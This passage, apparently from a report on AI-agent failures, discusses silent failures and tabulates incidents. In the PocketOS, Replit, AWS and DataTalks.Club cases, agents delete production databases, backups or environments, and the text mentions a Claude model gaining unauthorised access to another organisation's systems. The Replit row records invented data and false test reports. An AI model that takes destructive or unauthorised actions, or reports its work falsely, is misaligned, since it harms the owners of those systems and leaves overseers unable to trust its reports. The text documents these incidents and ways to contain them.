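Deletions are also unusually easy to notice, because the site stops working. A pipeline that overpays refunds by $15 could run for months without anyone writing about it. TechTarget mentions a case in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems and nobody detected it for months. Public incident reports therefore probably understate the share of silent failures. A shop can reduce this bias in its own records by counting every payment the verifier blocks and every error its audits find in closed cases.

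### The incidents compared

| Incident | What the agent did | What should have stopped it | Who noticed | What limited the loss | Recovery | What rests on one party's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted the production database and made its backups unavailable | A token limited to web domains, or a delayed deletion | Crane, who alerted Railway within ten minutes | Railway's ability to recover the data | More than 30 hours, and complete by 29 April | Whether Railway offered suitable narrower tokens |
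| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a production database during a freeze | Separate development and production databases | Lemkin | A working rollback | About a day after his first post | Invented data and false test reports (Lemkin) |
| AWS, December 2025 | Deleted and recreated an environment, according to the press | A narrower role, or a second person's approval | Not public | The outage affected one service in one region, according to Amazon. | 13 hours, according to the press | Kiro's decision (unnamed sources); no customer inquiries (Amazon) |
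| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deleted the site, its database and the visible snapshots | Separate projects, deletion protection, or approval of an exact list | Grigorev, when the site stopped loading | A hidden copy at AWS | About 24 hours | The sequence of events (Grigorev) |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | Nothing, according to TV4 | A working backup | Not public | The raw footage survived. | Premiere moved to 2027 | The human error (TV4); the AI agent (unnamed sources) |
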